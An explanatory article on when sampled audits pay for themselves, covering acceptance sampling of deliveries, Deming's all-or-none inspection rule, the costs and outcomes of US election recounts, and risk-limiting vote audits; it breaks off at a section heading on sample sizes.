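# When is it worth auditing a claim by checking a sample?

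## What a sampled audit costs and what it can return

A sampled audit checks a random selection of the items behind a claim instead of all of them. Tax offices, election boards, insurers and factories use sampled audits because a full check would cost more than they can afford or more than it would save. Each additional item checked adds to the cost. Whether it adds as much to the return depends on how common bad items are and on what the auditor does after finding one.

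Suppose a hotel orders 1,000 boxes of wine glasses, and the supplier states on the delivery note that every box holds 24 whole glasses. That statement is the claim, something the hotel can check against records or physical objects, and the supplier is the claimant. A box is the unit, the smallest thing the hotel can check separately. The sample is the set of boxes that a storeman picks at random and opens. A broken or missing glass is an error, and a box with any errors is a bad unit because it contradicts the claim. By convention, N is the total number of units and n is the number in the sample.

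The audit's cost per unit, c, is the wages for the few minutes it takes to open a box and count the glasses, say $1. Its fixed cost, F, is the cost of clearing a floor and bringing the pallets in from the loading bay, which is the same whether the storeman then opens one box or all of them.

The arithmetic below applies only if the storeman picks boxes at random. If he always opens the ones on top, a supplier who notices can put the bad boxes underneath.

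### The chance that a sample contains a bad unit

Let B be the number of bad units among the N. A sample misses them all only if every draw lands on one of the N − B good ones. The first draw does so with probability (N − B)/N. The storeman does not put an opened box back, so after one good box the next is good with probability (N − B − 1)/(N − 1), and the fractions go on shrinking a little. The detection probability, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad unit, is one minus their product:

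1 − [(N − B)/N] × [(N − B − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − B − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Write d for B/N, the share of units that are bad when the claim is false. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, each fraction stays close to 1 − d, and the expression reduces to

1 − (1 − d)^n

Statisticians call the exact formula hypergeometric and the short one binomial. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, assigns the exact formula to an isolated delivery and the short one to deliveries from a process that runs indefinitely. The two give similar results. With 20 bad boxes among 1,000, a sample of 149 contains at least one of them with probability 96.2% by the exact formula and 95.1% by the short one. With 200 bad boxes among 10,000, the exact figure is 95.2%. The short formula always gives a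 lower probability than the exact one, so an auditor who uses it is being slightly cautious. A delivery ten times as large needs almost the same sample, provided the share of bad units is the same.

### The return on one more unit

Suppose now that one bad unit is enough. The auditor finds it, rejects the claim and so prevents a loss. Let π be the chance, before any checking, that the claim is false, and L the loss averted by catching a false claim in time. L covers only what the auditor can still prevent, so money that has already gone for good does not count. The expected net return of a sample of n units is then

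π × L × [1 − (1 − d)^n] − F − c × n

The nth unit adds something only if the claim is false, the n − 1 units before it were all good, and it is itself bad. The chance of the last two together is d × (1 − d)^(n−1), which gets smaller with every unit. The auditor should therefore go on until the expected gain from the next unit has fallen to its cost:

π × L × d × (1 − d)^(n−1) = c

In one example, the claim has a 10% chance of being false, a false claim costs $1 million, 2% of the units are bad if it is false, each check costs $100, and there is no fixed cost. Checking the first unit averts an expected loss of $2,000. The 50th check averts $743, the 100th $271, the 149th just over $100, and the 150th just under $100. The auditor therefore stops after 149 units, having spent $14,900 for a 95% chance of catching a false claim. The expected loss averted is about $95,100, and the net return is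 about $80,200.

The fixed cost affects whether to begin the audit but not how many units to check, because it does not appear in the stopping rule. In this example, an auditor with a fixed cost of $50,000 should still check 149 units, and one with a fixed cost of $90,000 should check none.

Two break-even points are also easy to confuse. The audit as a whole saves more than it costs up to a sample of about 1,000 units, where the $100,000 spent equals the expected savings. But each unit after about the first 150 costs more than it adds to those savings. An auditor who checks only whether the whole audit pays for itself would therefore accept a sample of 900 units, including about 750 that cost more than they save.

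The formula assumes the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks one unit at a time and stops at the first bad one does slightly better, and should be willing to check a few more units, up to 154, because the later checks cost money only if the earlier units were all good. After 149 good units in a row, the chance that the claim is false has dropped from 10% to about 0.5%.

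The calculations so far assume that d is 2%. If d is 0.05%, or one bad unit in 2,000, and the other figures stay the same, checking the first unit is worth $50 and costs $100. Each later unit is worth less than the first, so no sample is worth its cost. An auditor who insisted on a 95% chance of detection would need to check about 5,990 units, spending $599,000 to guard against an expected loss of $100,000. The first unit breaks even when d equals c/(π × L), which is 0.1% here.

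| Share of units that are bad if the claim is false | Value of the first unit | Best sample | Cost of sample | Detection probability | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20,000 | 24 | $2,400 | 99.5% | $97,100 |
| 2% | $2,000 | 149 | $14,900 | 95.1% | $80,200 |
| 0.2% | $200 | 347 | $34,700 | 50.1% | $15,400 |
| 0.05% | $50 | 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The best sample size grows as bad units become rarer, then drops to zero once they are rare enough. When 0.2% of units are bad, the auditor pays more than twice as much as when 2% are bad and catches a false claim only half the time, though the false claim does the same $1 million of harm in every row. A claimant who can concentrate the falsehood in a few units is therefore much safer from a random sample than one who has to spread it across many.

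In practice, d is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it describes a situation the auditor has usually not seen. The auditor can average over several guesses. One who thinks 2% and 0.05% equally likely should stop at 128 units, which is much closer to the best sample size for 2% than to the best size for 0.05%, because nearly all the expected benefit comes from the 2% case.

### When the auditor corrects each error separately

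If the hotel's storeman replaces the broken glasses he finds, but doesn't send the delivery back or open more boxes because of them, then finding a bad box only saves the hotel the trouble that box would have caused. The chance that the next box is bad stays the same.

Let p be the average share of bad units and m the cost of missing one. Checking a random unit returns p × m on average and costs c, whether it is the first unit or the last. The familiar advice to stop when returns diminish makes sense only where the first discovery decides the matter, as it did in the $1 million example. The two situations are easy to confuse because in both a person opens boxes and counts glasses.

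If the return per unit is constant, either every unit is worth checking or none is. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming made this into a rule for factories that buy parts, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the version in his book *Out of the Crisis*. That version assumes that the buyer is dealing with a single kind of part and tests the finished product before it leaves. It also assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail that test, that a good part never does, and that replacements for bad parts are available.

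Let r be the average cost of finding a replacement. Testing every part costs c + p × r per part, the test itself plus a replacement for the share that fails. Testing none costs p × (m + r), because each bad part now turns up in a finished product, which somebody has to take apart, repair and test again before fitting the replacement. If the buyer tests a random fraction f of the parts, the average cost per part is

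p × (m + r) + f × (c − p × m)

This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is at one end or the other. The line slopes down when p is greater than c/m, so the buyer should test everything, and it slopes up when p is smaller, so the buyer should test nothing. The replacement cost r doesn't affect the choice because the buyer pays it either way.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that puts 60 integrated circuits in each set. Testing a circuit costs $0.30, and correcting a bad one that gets into a set costs $30, so the break-even rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, yet the company tested all of them, losing almost 30 cents per circuit and nearly $18 per set. In another example, clerical work passes from one area of a department store to the next. Checking a transaction costs $0.25, and a mistake that gets through costs $500 on average, so the break-even rate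 is one in 2,000. One transaction in 1,000 contains a mistake, so the store should check every transaction, spending 25 cents on each to save an average of 50 cents.

SPC for Excel also describes a classroom version with playing cards, in which clubs are the defective parts and each player needs fifteen good cards. If each inspection costs $1 and each missed club costs $10, inspecting every card costs about $20 and inspecting none costs about $42. With the same pack and share of clubs, but at $2 per inspection and $5 per missed club, inspecting every card costs about $40 and inspecting none costs about $29, so inspecting none becomes the cheaper policy.

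"Nothing" in this rule still requires the buyer to look at enough parts, often enough, to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, describes this as a state of randomness, like drawing handfuls blindfolded from a mixture of black and white beans. The number of black beans varies from handful to handful, but the mixture does not change, so a manufacturer whose process behaves this way can predict the range of tomorrow's output from today's.

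### Objections to the all-or-none rule

Most of the critics accept the algebra but object that a buyer seldom has the numbers to put into it. Puntel points out that a buyer needs an accurate estimate of p, which requires a fairly large inspection before deciding whether to inspect. The rate may then drift, so the buyer has to repeat that inspection from time to time. The two costs are no easier to estimate, because they depend on figures from several departments and the same analyst can get quite different answers by counting slightly different things. An analyst without good figures will be tempted to overstate the cost of a missed defect, and full inspection then becomes a habit regardless of the true defect rate.

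Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, has the same difficulty with the cost of a missed defect. The largest part of it is damage to the company's reputation, which nobody can reliably convert into dollars. Deming wrote in the 1975 paper that no dollar value can be placed on a customer's unhappiness over a defective item, and doubted that Japanese manufacturers would have taken up statistical quality control at all if they had waited for a cost-benefit analysis in 1949. The rule can still be used, because a buyer who cannot fix m can often say whether it is above or below c/p, and the decision depends only on that. For the television maker, testing every circuit would have made sense only if it had put the cost of a bad circuit above $2,000, rather than at $30.

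Papadakis, an industrial quality supervisor, reviewed several manufacturing cases in *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985). Practice in those cases agreed with the criterion, and full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In several of the cases, this had not happened over a long period, and full inspection seemed likely to remain necessary indefinitely.

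The most important objection is to the assumption that the process is steady. Puntel lists ordinary ways this fails: a well-run process occasionally goes out of control, a conscientious supplier has a bad week, a carrier drops a pallet. Papadakis likewise says the criterion depends critically on the inspector receiving no batches made while the process was out of control. Once batches differ from one another, a sample can be useful in a way that the all-or-none rule doesn't account for.

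### When a sample beats both

Deming's case against sampling relied on a theorem that the statistician Alexander Mood published in 1943. If every unit has the same fixed chance of being bad, independently of the others, then the number of bad units in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch, just as the results of ten tosses of a fair coin are unrelated to the results of the next ten.

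Brown and Rutemiller give a worked example in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*. A process turns out 5% defective items in batches of 500. The inspector tests 20 items from each batch at $2 apiece and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. Otherwise the inspector tests the remaining 480. About 7.5% of batches fail, and the scheme costs 22.4 cents per manufactured item, compared with $2 for testing everything. But if the process is steady, the batches that fail are no worse than the ones that pass, so the scheme amounts to testing a random 11% of the output. Finding a defective item then costs $40 on average, the same as it would by testing items without the scheme.

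Suppose the hotel takes regular deliveries of 1,000 boxes, and the share of bad boxes varies between deliveries. Checking a box costs $1, and a bad box that reaches the dining room costs $20, so checking breaks even when 5% of boxes are bad. In nine deliveries out of ten, 1% of the boxes are bad. In the tenth, a careless driver has left 20% of them bad. The average is 2.9%, so by the all-or-none rule the hotel should check nothing. A simple alternative is to open 20 boxes, then open all the rest if two or more are bad. The figures exclude replacement glasses, which the hotel pays for under every policy.

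| Policy | Average cost per delivery, rates of 1% and 20% | Average cost per delivery, steady rate of 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $580 | $580 |
| Check every box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Check 20, then all if two or more are bad | $327 | $635 |

The average rate is the same in both columns. Where deliveries differ, sampling saves $253 over the next best policy and brings the hotel's total cost close to the $280 it would pay if it knew in advance which deliveries were bad. In the second column, where deliveries are all alike, the same sample wastes $55 because checking 20 boxes gives the hotel no new information about the other 980. On this reasoning, a sample is worth its cost when the error rate is unknown or changes between batches, and the possible rates lie on both sides of break-even. If the bad deliveries had contained only 4% bad boxes, the hotel would have been right to leave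 them alone too, so identifying them would have saved nothing.

Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 2*, objects that users of acceptance sampling plans must hold two contradictory beliefs, that each batch is uniform and that successive batches are completely different. He has a fair point about differences between batches, since without them there is nothing to find out. But the method doesn't require each batch to be uniform. If the inspector draws the sample at random from the whole batch, the formula holds even if the bad units are all in one corner.

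The American military standard 105D deals with the unknown rate by using past results to decide how strict the next check should be. Brown and Rutemiller reported that an estimated 13,000 or more industrial plants used it. After two rejections in five batches, the inspector keeps the same sample size but tolerates fewer defects. After five acceptances in a row, the inspector returns to the normal plan. After ten in a row, with few enough defects among them, the inspector can use a smaller sample. If a supplier is still under the stricter plan after ten batches, sampling stops until quality improves. Moving from a sample to a larger or full check because of the sample's results is called escalation, and most of the value in the hotel's plan comes from it.

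This approach also fails when errors are very rare. Baudin gives the example of a supplier who has delivered a million units, in daily batches of 1,000, with three defects in total. With no inspection, the next batch is free of defects with probability 99.6%. To raise that to 99.7%, the buyer has to check 260 of the 1,000 units, and to reach 99.9% he has to check 760. Each further tenth of a percentage point requires checking about 250 more units, so returns hardly diminish. This is because a batch from this supplier almost never contains more than one defect, and a single bad unit among N is equally likely to be the first unit checked or the last. With B equal to 1, the exact detection formula becomes n/N, so the chance of detection rises in proportion to the number of units checked. The best choice is again to check every unit or none, even though one discovery would settle the matter.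 In Baudin's example, a buyer who finds one defect reports the problem to the supplier and inspects every unit until it is resolved.

### Four ways for an audit to pay

The hotel can earn back the cost of opening boxes by correcting what it finds, which is worth the same for every random box. It can also use the sample to decide what to do with the whole delivery, though each further box normally adds less to that decision. The decision can have more than two options. ASTM, the standards organisation, notes in a sampling standard that a buyer may return a rejected batch, keep it, put it to another use, scrap it or rework it. The buyer may also check every article in the batch and take out the bad ones, which is called rectifying inspection. The hotel's plan was of this last type, because it used the sample to decide whether correcting everything was worthwhile.

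The other two sources of return, extrapolation and deterrence, extend beyond the units checked. In extrapolation, the auditor applies the sample's error rate to all the units, as public insurers do when they reclaim money from a doctor's practice. In deterrence, claimants who expect a check do not make the false claim. Puntel thinks the indirect effect on suppliers, who improve their methods or lose the customer, probably matters much more than the bad parts the inspectors catch.

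One audit can draw on all four, and their combined return can exceed its cost even when one alone would not. In the example with one bad unit in 2,000, the first check returned $50 less than it cost. If each check also recovered an average of $60 from small errors unrelated to the main claim, it would be worth checking every unit.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes, though everything above assumes they don't. Deming thought inspection results were too often unreliable and caused strife because people on the factory floor did not trust the measurements. He treated measurement as a production process whose product is figures, and he counted losses from false reports, false signals and needless retesting among the ordinary faults of a badly run plant.

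A checker can miss a bad unit or flag a good one. Let s be the chance that the checker recognises a bad unit. In the detection formula, d then becomes s × d. If s is 80% in the $1 million example, the share of bad units at which the first check breaks even rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The best sample grows from 149 to 172 units to make up for the missed ones, and the net return falls to about $76,600. Checking more units helps only if the misses are independent of each other. If the checker cannot recognise a certain kind of fault at all, a larger sample will not reveal it.

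False alarms, by contrast, reduce the number of units worth checking. Suppose that the checker misses nothing but flags one good unit in 100, and that a $5,000 second look always reveals the mistake. False alarms then add about $50 to the expected cost of each $100 check. The first unit breaks even at 0.15%, and the best sample shrinks to 129 units, for a net return of about $73,300. If the checker makes both kinds of error, the best sample is 147 units, almost as many as with a perfect checker, and the net return is about $68,600.

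Deming's rule bends in the same way without breaking. Let a be the chance that the checker flags a good unit and g the cost of each false alarm. Checking everything pays when p is greater than

(c + a × g) / (s × m + a × g)

Suppose the hotel's storeman recognises 80% of the bad boxes and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, and each wrong rejection costs $5. The break-even rate of bad boxes rises from 5% to 6.8%. The total cost is still linear in the number of boxes he opens, so the best choice is still to open all of them or none.

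Even with perfect checkers, chance causes some false alarms. Under the hotel's plan, 1.7% of good deliveries show two bad boxes among the 20 sampled, and the storeman then opens 980 more unnecessarily. Factory plans accept such a risk on purpose. The convention given in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, is for the buyer to reject one batch in 20 when quality is exactly at the acceptable level, and to choose a lower rate where rejecting good batches is expensive.

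False flags do far more damage when the auditor rejects a claim on the first one without a second look. With the checker who wrongly flags one good unit in 100, an entirely true claim has a 78% chance of drawing at least one false flag in a sample of 149. Nine claims in ten are true in this example, so about 70% of all audits would reject a true claim. If each wrongful rejection costs $100,000 in lost business or legal fees, the net return drops from about $80,000 to $14,000. The auditor can limit the harm by checking fewer units, but even at the best sample size, about 50, the audit returns only about $37,000, roughly half of what it returns when every flag gets a $5,000 second look.

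## Full recounts of votes

In a full recount, officials count every ballot a second time, so n equals N. No error is missed because its ballot was left out of a sample, and the remaining doubt is whether the second count is right. The claim is that a named candidate won, the claimant is the office that announced the result, and the unit is a ballot. A bad unit is a ballot that the first count recorded wrongly. One bad unit was enough to defeat the claim in the $1 million example, but an election result can be correct despite thousands of them, because errors that favour one candidate cancel errors that favour the other. The announced winner is wrong only if the errors left after cancelling exceed the margin.

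### What starts a recount and who pays

Every American state except Mississippi and Tennessee allows recounts, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states have changed their recount laws in 2025* (2025). A close enough result triggers one automatically in 27 states and Washington, DC, though seven of these require an exact tie, as Otis and Williams (2026) report in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*. The study is the latest in a series from FairVote, which campaigns for changes to election law. Colorado recounts automatically when the gap is at most 0.5% of the winner's votes. In North Carolina, a trailing candidate in a district race can request a recount if the gap is at most 1% of all votes.

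States pay for automatic recounts. For requested recounts, Ballotpedia's *Who pays for recounts and contested elections?* (2024) counts 23 states where the requester pays, six where the state does and 12 where it depends on the circumstances. In Colorado, requesters pay in advance and get the money back if the recount reverses the result or shows that the gap was small enough for an automatic recount. According to the *Recount FAQ* of Douglas County, Colorado, a requester who lost by less than 5% pays only for the extra staff and supplies, while one who lost by more also pays a share of the county office's normal running costs.

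Fees do not deter every candidate with a hopeless case. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* describes a Colorado candidate who trailed by 14 percentage points, paid $256,000 for a recount and gained 13 votes.

### Counting by hand and by machine

A machine recount scans the paper ballots again. In a hand recount, people read each ballot, which takes longer and costs more. Hand recounts have also changed margins more than machine recounts have, and FairVote presumes this is because people judge a voter's intent differently from a scanner. In Marinette, Wisconsin, officials found hundreds of absentee ballots with red ink, ballpoint or incomplete marks that a scanner might not read, and a second scan can miss the same ballots.

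Some states use a small hand count to choose the recount method. In Colorado, officials pick voting machines at random and compare their totals with a hand count of the same ballots, according to Citizens for Election Integrity Minnesota's *Colorado Recount Laws*. If the totals match, or voters' mistakes explain the differences, officials may recount by machine. Otherwise, the law presumes that they will use the paper records to determine the result.

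Hand counting is not generally more accurate than scanning. *Learning from Recounts*, by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, compares first counts with recounts in two Wisconsin elections. In 2011, when officials recounted everything by hand, the average error in the first count was 0.28% where people had counted and 0.15% where scanners had. In 2016, the figures were 0.24% and 0.12% in counties that recounted by hand. In counties that recounted at least partly by machine, the error for scanned ballots was similar, at 0.14%. This fits the study's conclusion that most discrepancies come from administrative mistakes, such as copying a total wrongly, rather than from the method of reading ballots.

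### Statewide recounts since 2000

Otis and Williams counted 7,437 statewide general elections between 2000 and 2025. Officials completed 37 full recounts, or one for every 201 elections. Of these recounts, 23 were automatic and 14 were requested. Three changed the winner. On average, a recount moved the margin by 536 votes, or 0.03% of the vote, and the leader's advantage grew more often than it shrank.

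In Washington's 2004 election for governor, Dino Rossi led by 261 votes before the recount and lost by 129 after it. In Vermont's 2006 election for state auditor, the candidate who initially led by 137 votes lost by 102 after the recount, mostly because some towns had recorded hand counts inaccurately on election night. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, Norm Coleman led by 215 votes before the recount and lost to Al Franken by 225 after it. All three initial leads were 0.06% or less, while the other 34 recounts began from a median margin of 0.18%.

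Three wrong winners in 7,437 elections is a minimum, since nobody fully recounted the other 7,400. The true number is probably close to three if counting errors are always as small as those the recounts found, because the elections that were not fully recounted mostly had wider margins. It would be higher if some of those results contained a large error that nobody looked for.

### Wisconsin in 2016 and 2020

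In 2016, Donald Trump led Hillary Clinton in Wisconsin by 22,617 votes, or 0.76%. Jill Stein, the Green candidate, had only about 31,000 votes but requested a recount because she said someone might have tampered with the voting machines. She paid $3.5 million in advance. CBS News (2016) reported that the final cost was lower, at $2,005,603, because counties had made their estimates in a hurry and did not want to guess too low. A court let each county choose its method, and 51 of the 72 counted entirely by hand. The state's elections supervisor reported in a presentation, *Wisconsin Presidential Recount Experience* (Hein, 2017), that almost 3 million ballots were counted in about 12 days. Trump gained 844 votes and Clinton 713, so his lead grew by 131.

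These net changes hide most of the errors. If one precinct gives a candidate five votes too many and another gives her five too few, her total is right although ten votes are wrong. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore added up the differences for each candidate in each of 3,636 reporting units, ignoring their direction. The sum was 17,681, or 0.59% of votes. This measure is still imperfect, because a vote moved from one candidate to another counts twice and opposite errors within a unit cancel out.

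About 70% of the total came from write-in votes, which some counties had not counted properly either time. Without write-ins, the total was 5,071, or 0.17%. The study estimated that a ballot-by-ballot comparison would have found errors in 0.86% of ballots, but it got that figure by extending a line through four points, one each for the state, county, municipality and reporting-unit levels.

In 2020, Trump trailed Joe Biden in Wisconsin by about 0.6%. A statewide recount would have cost nearly $8 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020), so his campaign chose to recount only Milwaukee and Dane, the two most Democratic-leaning counties. A recount of counties chosen this way reveals little about the rest of the state. Officials recounted more than 800,000 ballots, and Biden's lead grew by 87 votes.

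The final bill for Wisconsin's 2020 presidential recount was $2,455,147, according to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Final Recount Costs and Refund for 2020 Presidential Recount*. Much of the cost did not depend closely on the number of ballots. Milwaukee County spent nearly a third of its $1.69 million on renting space, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. Dane County spent $243,000 on people to count ballots and $104,000 on police, Wisconsin Law Journal (2020) reported. The commission's director attributed the higher cost to the space and security that the pandemic required.

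### Cost per ballot, per corrected vote and per reversed winner

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Organization Suggests Best Practices for Election Recounts* (2014) reports what counties spent on two of the recounts that changed the winner. The table compares these costs with Wisconsin's. The figures are not adjusted for inflation and exclude what the campaigns spent on lawyers.

| Recount | Cost | Cost per ballot | Change in margin | Cost per vote of change | Winner changed |
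|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 2004 | $1,160,000 | $0.42 | 390 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Minnesota 2008 | $460,000 | $0.16 | 440 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Wisconsin 2016 | $2,005,603 | $0.67 | 131 | $15,300 | No |
| Wisconsin 2020, two counties | $2,455,147 | About $3 | 87 | $28,200 | No |

Wisconsin's 2016 recount looks cheap per ballot. Cost per ballot is useful for comparing ways of counting, but it would have been the same if the first count had contained no errors.

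The cost per corrected vote, which takes the number of errors into account, was $113 in 2016 for all votes, or $395 without the write-ins. The all-or-none rule for separately corrected errors applies here. With an error rate of 0.17% and a cost of 67 cents per ballot, a full recount is worthwhile if correcting one vote is worth more than $395. People disagree about whether a correction is worth anything when the winner stays the same. Ansolabehere and colleagues think it is, because the legitimacy of elections depends on showing that officials managed them competently. Someone who cares only about the winner would pay nothing for the 2016 corrections. A careless first count in a landslide election would give a low cost per corrected vote because there would be many votes to correct.

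The relevant figure for that person is the cost per reversed winner, which has to be calculated from the whole series because neither Wisconsin recount reversed a result. If the average statewide recount cost between $460,000 and $2 million, the 37 together cost between $17 million and $74 million, or about $6 million to $25 million per reversed winner. In FairVote's previous edition, 15 of the 36 recounts, including all three reversals, had margins within 0.1%. Had states recounted only those 15, the cost per reversal would have been between $2.3 million and $10 million.

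### The margin at which a recount stops paying

A full recount finds nearly every error, so its net return is approximately π × L − C. Here π is the chance that the announced winner is wrong, L is the value of seating the right one, and C is the total cost, F + c × N.

The chance π that a recount reverses the result falls quickly as the margin grows. Madsen (2013) confirmed in *Obenshain says vote recounts have reversed 3 of the 4 closest statewide* that, by late 2013, recounts had reversed three of the four statewide results this century with margins under 300 votes. Recounts reversed three of the 15 results with margins within 0.1%, and none of the 21 with wider margins. But 21 cases are too few to show that the chance is tiny, since a true rate of 13% would still produce no reversals in that many recounts about one time in 20.

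The size of past shifts helps. Suppose that a recount is equally likely to move the margin either way, and that larger shifts become exponentially rarer. If s is the average shift and m the margin, the chance of reversal is

π = ½ × e^(−m/s)

With s at 0.03%, the exponential assumption predicts about one shift as large as Vermont's 0.11 points in 37 recounts. A bell curve with the same average predicts about one in 300, so the exponential assumption looks safer.

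| Margin | Chance of reversal | Value of the right winner at which a $2 million recount breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 36% | $5.6 million |
| 0.03% | 18% | $11 million |
| 0.06% | 7% | $30 million |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | $112 million |
| 0.25% | 1 in 8,300 | $17 billion |
| 0.5% | 1 in 35 million | $69 trillion |

Setting π × L equal to C gives the margin above which the recount cannot pay:

m = s × ln(L / 2C)

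If electing the right winner is worth $1 billion, the limit is 0.17%. Multiplying that value by ten raises the limit by only 0.07 percentage points, so people who disagree greatly about the value should still choose similar limits. FairVote recommends automatic recounts for margins within 0.1%. Colorado's limit of 0.5% is very hard to justify based on ordinary counting errors. Large states should set lower limits because errors cancel more completely there. FairVote's *Statewide Election Recounts, 2000-2015* found an average shift of 0.016% in elections with more than two million votes, which would lower the $1 billion limit to 0.09%.

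The recounts that followed the elections of 3 November 2026 mostly moved totals by even less. In North Carolina's 5th congressional district, Virginia Foxx trailed by 331 votes, or about 0.12%, according to IBTimes UK's *'This Is a Tiny Deficit'*. Dillon's *Britt hanging on in key senate race* reported that she had gained two votes after one county finished, and that a state senator's lead had slipped from 228 to 225. In an Ohio statehouse race, officials counted about 5% of ballots by hand and then rescanned them all, and everything matched, according to K99.1 FM's *Montgomery County Board of Elections completes recount of razor-close house race* (2026). In very small districts, a single ballot can matter. Four members of New Hampshire's House won by one vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). Minnesota's 1st congressional district, with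 a gap of about 320 votes, still faced a possible recount in the week of 30 November, according to The Rio Times' *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races* (2026).

The formula does not cover fraud or gross mistakes. In Wisconsin's 2011 Supreme Court election, a data entry error left out the entire city of Brookfield, and correcting it erased the apparent winner's statewide lead. The county clerk found the mistake before the recount, but a first tally can evidently be wrong by about 0.5%. When someone suspects an error that large, the relevant test is to compare π with C/L directly, without the margin formula. If a recount costs $2 million and electing the right candidate is worth $1 billion, π has to be at least one in 500. At $100 billion, one in 50,000 is enough. Stein's request depended on this kind of suspicion, which officials can also test with a random sample at much lower cost.

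### The loser's acceptance

Defenders reply that a recount is worth paying for even when the winner stays the same, because it persuades the losing side to accept the result. After Stein's recount, the state commission's chairman, Mark Thomsen, said that "not only Wisconsin but the world knows our system has integrity", according to WPR's *Wisconsin Completes Presidential Recount*. Ansolabehere and colleagues observe that the public soon forgot the recount, most likely because the totals had barely changed. In a 2026 North Carolina statehouse race, Dane Scalise trailed by 77 votes, and a machine recount added one vote to his opponent's total. Dillon writes that Scalise reportedly called to congratulate the winner.

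Trump's 2020 recount in Wisconsin had no such effect. Before the counting had finished, he promised to challenge the result in court, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump falls short in Wisconsin recount he paid $3 million for*, an unofficial copy of a news report. FairVote argues that recounting results that are not close undermines trust in elections, but it cites no survey to support this. The evidence in favour of recounts is also weak, because Thomsen was praising a system he helped to run and Scalise might have conceded anyway.

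Wisconsin's 2016 recount cost $2 million. At a margin of 0.76%, there was almost no chance that ordinary errors had produced the wrong winner, so to justify the cost, the reassurance would have had to be worth only 67 cents per voter. Stein's donors paid for the recount, so any reassurance was free to Wisconsin's voters.

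## Sampled audits of vote counts

Testing the suspicion behind Wisconsin's 2016 recount would have required a random sample of about 630 ballots if the scanners had kept a record that could be matched to each ballot, and about 80,000 if they had not.

Election officials call this kind of check a risk-limiting audit. According to Lovato's *Risk Limiting Audits Practical Application*, the statistician Philip Stark introduced the idea in 2007. Auditors draw ballots at random until the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election.

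The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that a wrong winner will stand without a full hand count. It applies only to contests where the announced winner is wrong. Most announced winners are right, and the audit cannot replace them, because only a full hand count can change the result. A 10% limit therefore does not mean that one audited result in ten is wrong. If about one statewide winner in 2,500 is wrong, as past recounts suggest, a 10% limit would leave a wrong winner in at most one contest in 25,000.

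### Why finding an error is not enough

Earlier statistical designs set the sample size to give officials a good chance of finding at least one error if the announced winner had really lost. This is the ordinary detection probability, with misread ballots as the bad units. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, point out that this approach makes sense only where a single error is alarming. A touchscreen machine's count should match a perfect paper trail exactly. But when voters mark ballots with a pen, a scanner and a human reader will sometimes disagree, and almost any sizeable sample will contain such a ballot. The auditor must then either count every ballot because of one faint mark or ignore the finding.

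The 2008 audit in Boulder County, Colorado, had a large chance of finding an error if a local result was wrong, assuming that no batch could have more than 20% of its votes wrong. It found errors in some contests, but the plan had no rule for what to do next. Hall and colleagues also reject the 20% assumption, because a voting system in Humboldt County, California, had silently dropped a whole batch of 197 ballots.

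A risk-limiting audit is designed to have a high, preset chance of leading to a full hand count whenever that count would show a different winner. Auditors can therefore stop before a full count even if they find errors, provided the sample contains clearly fewer errors than a wrong result would have produced.

Klotz (2017), in *Objection to all rules pertaining to RLA as unnecessary*, argued as clerk of Douglas County, Colorado, that the county's existing check of 500 ballots was enough. His consultant calculated that, with 50,000 ballots and a winner on 51%, a random sample of 457 has a 99% chance of containing a misread ballot if the result is wrong. This holds for ballots drawn individually, but the county drew five stacks of 100. In this example, 500 misread ballots could change the winner, and they could all be in five of the 500 stacks. A random draw of five stacks would then include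 at least one of those only about 5% of the time.

### From the ballot box to the stopping test

Officials start an audit by checking that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the voters cast them. They then prepare a manifest, a list of every container and the number of ballots in it. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give an example with 71,026 ballots in 350 batches, of which the first holds 227 and the second 903. With this list, officials can identify ballot 300 as the 73rd sheet in the second batch. The total in the manifest should match the number of ballots in the reported results.

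Next, officials roll ten-sided dice in public, and a published program turns the digits into a list of ballots to fetch. They do this after reporting the results, since a cheat who knew the sample in advance could count those ballots correctly and miscount others.

People then find each listed ballot and read it by eye. In a comparison audit, they check their reading against the machine's record of the same ballot and confirm that all the machine's records add up to the announced totals. In a ballot-polling audit, they have no such records and use the sample like an opinion poll of the ballots.

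For a comparison audit with a 10% limit, Lindeman and Stark let the auditors stop after n ballots if

n ≥ [4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5 × o₂ − 0.6 × u₁ − 4.4 × u₂)] / m

Here m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast, including blank ones. The machine overstated the lead by one vote on o₁ of the sampled ballots and by two votes on o₂, and it understated the lead by one vote on u₁ and by two votes on u₂.

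Suppose the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500, out of 10,000 ballots, so m is 5%. The auditors can stop after 96 ballots if all of them match. If the machine missed a faint vote for the runner-up on one ballot, they need 124. If it instead counted one of the runner-up's votes for the winner, they need 236. They keep drawing ballots until the sample is large enough or they have counted every ballot, and they may switch to a full count at any point.

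### Sample sizes for a given margin

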